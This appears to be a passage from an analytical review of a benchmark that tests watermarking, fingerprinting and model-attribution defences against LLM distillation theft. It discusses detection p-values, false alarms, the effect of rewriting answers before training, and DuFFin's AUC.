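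The three marks barely changed the students' accuracy, but the tests did not detect them. The fingerprint test gave p-values between 0.88 and 1 for all three students trained on marked answers. GINSEW's signal scores were around 10^−20 whether students were trained on marked or unmarked answers. Liu and colleagues report that GINSEW separated the two groups most clearly under QEDKS, but scores this small are effectively zero, and the differences between them are probably rounding errors.

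For SeqKD, the radioactivity test gave a p-value of 0.36 after training on unmarked answers and 0.32 after training on marked ones. For SODA, the values were 0.03 and 0.18, so the student trained on unmarked answers looked more suspicious.

Much of this was predictable from earlier research. The benchmark's green-list watermark uses a four-token window. Sander and colleagues found that student models hardly inherited the watermark at that window length, even when trained on about 14 million tokens. The benchmark's 1,000 answers, each at most 1,536 tokens long, contain no more than about 1.5 million. The missing signal may therefore reflect too little text, too little training and an unsuitable window, and it is weak evidence about a campaign that collects millions of answers.

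In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter student learned from 40,000 marked passages of 512 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, in three passes. The test then detected about 80% of the student's texts. The teacher's weights carried this watermark, which was of a different kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. But the study does show that a student can pick up a mark even if the thief trains only a small set of added weights, as in the benchmark.

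The benchmark also produced a serious false alarm. The QEDKS student trained on unmarked answers got a p-value of 2.6 × 10^−8 on the radioactivity test, almost the same as the student trained on marked ones. If the test were accurate, an unmarked student would get a p-value that low about once in 40 million tries. Liu and colleagues don't explain the result. This student had learned from the teacher, but the test falsely detected a watermark, and it could do the same to an innocent company's model.

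Only the comparison with an unmarked student exposed the error. *WoE Wrote It?* recommends including such control students when setting the threshold, because its test flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of the control students' texts when it should have flagged 1%. Chang and colleagues likewise think a verifier who doesn't know the test's limits is more likely to cause harm than publishing ways to weaken the test.

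### What rewriting the answers cost the thief

Liu and colleagues also let the thief rewrite watermarked answers before training, either by paraphrasing them with a model called DIPPER or by translating them into French and back. They tested this only with SeqKD and, according to their set-up description, only with the Llama models. The table gives the results for the green-list watermark. Its last column shows the p-values as z-scores, the measure used earlier for watermark tests.

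| Training text | Accuracy | Fidelity | p-value | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 58.29% | 0.374 | 0.901 | −1.3 |
| Marked | 58.05% | 0.377 | 0.309 | 0.5 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.05% | 0.173 | 0.528 | −0.1 |
| Marked, then translated and back | 48.62% | 0.088 | 0.797 | −0.8 |

The z-score falls after rewriting, but this does not show that the thief removed part of the watermark, because training on marked text had not clearly raised the score. A fall from 4.6 for the marked student to −0.1 for the paraphrased one would clearly show that rewriting worked. Here the marked student scored only 0.5, and nearly a third of students that had never seen the watermark would score at least that high. All four values lie within the normal range for unmarked students, so the differences between them may be chance.

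Liu and colleagues state this rule themselves and conclude that the fingerprint and GINSEW fail it. They still say that both kinds of rewriting weaken the green-list watermark, but a p-value of 0.309 does not support that claim.

The harm to the student's accuracy is clearer, at least for back-translation, which lowered it by more than nine points. The two-point loss from paraphrasing may be noise. Compared with the unmarked student, training on fingerprinted answers raised accuracy by 2.0 points and training on GINSEW's answers lowered it by 2.0, though neither mark should have affected ability that much. Fidelity fell by more than half in every rewriting test, but this would matter little to a thief who only wants a capable product.

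A large laboratory could probably rewrite answers with less damage by replacing both rewriting tools, which are older, specialised models, with a strong language model that keeps formulas and code intact.

### DuFFin and the two kinds of descent

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to recognise a stolen model after the thief has modified its weights, for example by training it further or storing them less precisely. The first test sends selected safety and reasoning prompts to the original and suspect models and uses a trained encoder to compare their responses. The second asks both models multiple-choice questions on many subjects and counts how often their answers differ. It assumes that a thief's additional training rarely changes what a model knows across many subjects.

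The results use a measure called AUC. If every real copy is paired with every unrelated model, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the copy looks more like the protected model. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Yan and colleagues reported an AUC of at least 0.99 for modified versions of four models.

Liu and colleagues used only the multiple-choice part, with 508 questions. The table shows how often each model chose the same option as the 72-billion-parameter teacher.

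| Model | Role in the test | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Control | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Control | 54.7% |
| QEDKS student | Copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Control | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Control; starting point of all three students | 27.8% |
| SODA student | Copy | 25.4% |
| SeqKD student | Copy | 25.2% |

Three copies and four controls make 12 pairs. The copy scored higher in only two of them, both involving the QEDKS student, so the AUC is 2/12, or 0.167.

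The choice of controls partly explains this poor result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the highest agreement, is related to the teacher because both come from the same developer and the same generation of models. Capable models also tend to agree because they know the correct answer. A test that counted shared mistakes might better distinguish copying from knowledge. The SeqKD and SODA students agreed with the teacher slightly less often than their starting model did, which is further evidence that they had learned little from it.

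DuFFin's purpose also doesn't match the way the benchmark uses it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) defines two models as related if their weights come from a common ancestor. Under that definition, a student trained from scratch is unrelated to its teacher even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. The weights of the benchmark's students come from Qwen2.5-7B, and the 72-billion-parameter teacher only wrote their training text.

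DuFFin's own example of distillation has the same problem. Yan and colleagues report that the method correctly matched R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with Qwen2.5-14B. But DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Qwen2.5-14B on answers from R1. DuFFin therefore identified the model whose weights DeepSeek reused, not its teacher, R1.

Other methods try to identify the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares a suspect's texts with those of several possible teachers, adjusts for how much models' texts resemble each other in general, and names no teacher if no candidate stands out. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detecting distillation from a model alone as very difficult, so it compares the model with an earlier version and looks for a teacher whose answers the newer version has come to prefer.

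Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, found that a single answer is too weak a signal to judge reliably whether a model was copied. They combine evidence from a set of test questions into one p-value, which estimates how often an independently trained model would look equally suspicious. The benchmark includes none of these three methods, so its result for DuFFin should not count against them.

### How far the results reach

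The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July are about 12,000 times the benchmark's standard budget. Liu and colleagues tried four of the attacks with 10,000 queries, but without any defence. With the larger budget, SeqKD's fidelity fell from 0.337 to 0.139, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in the student's answers rose from 12% to 46%. Training on more of the teacher's answers should not normally make a student worse at imitating it, so the fixed training settings were probably wrong for the larger dataset. A laboratory would notice the repetition and adjust the settings.

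Real traffic is also more mixed than the benchmark's batches, each of which contained only attack queries or only honest ones. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that proxy services mixing distillation with other customers' requests charge for access, so they profit from carrying as much traffic as possible. This makes detection harder than in the benchmark. However, a provider's access log also contains account data, which the tested detectors don't use.

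The benchmark also measures students immediately after distillation, so even the clear effect on QEDKS might not persist after the further training tested in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*.

Jiang's competing benchmark, DistillGuard, covers only one attack, but it also measures the harm to honest customers, which Liu and colleagues leave out. Paraphrasing, for example, lowered the teacher's programming score for these customers by 9% to 12%. The student's score fell by more than 7% in only one of 27 combinations of defence and test. The two benchmarks use different defences, but in both, most altered answers barely affected the student.

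Libon and colleagues argue that an evaluation of any defence is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's query and data budgets and how the attacker can use the API. The benchmark provides much of this information, but only for one attacker with modest resources. Nobody appears to have replicated it yet, but the code is public, so other researchers could repeat the watermark tests with a two-token window, more training and a larger budget. This would show whether the marks were missing because the watermarks failed or because of the test set-up.
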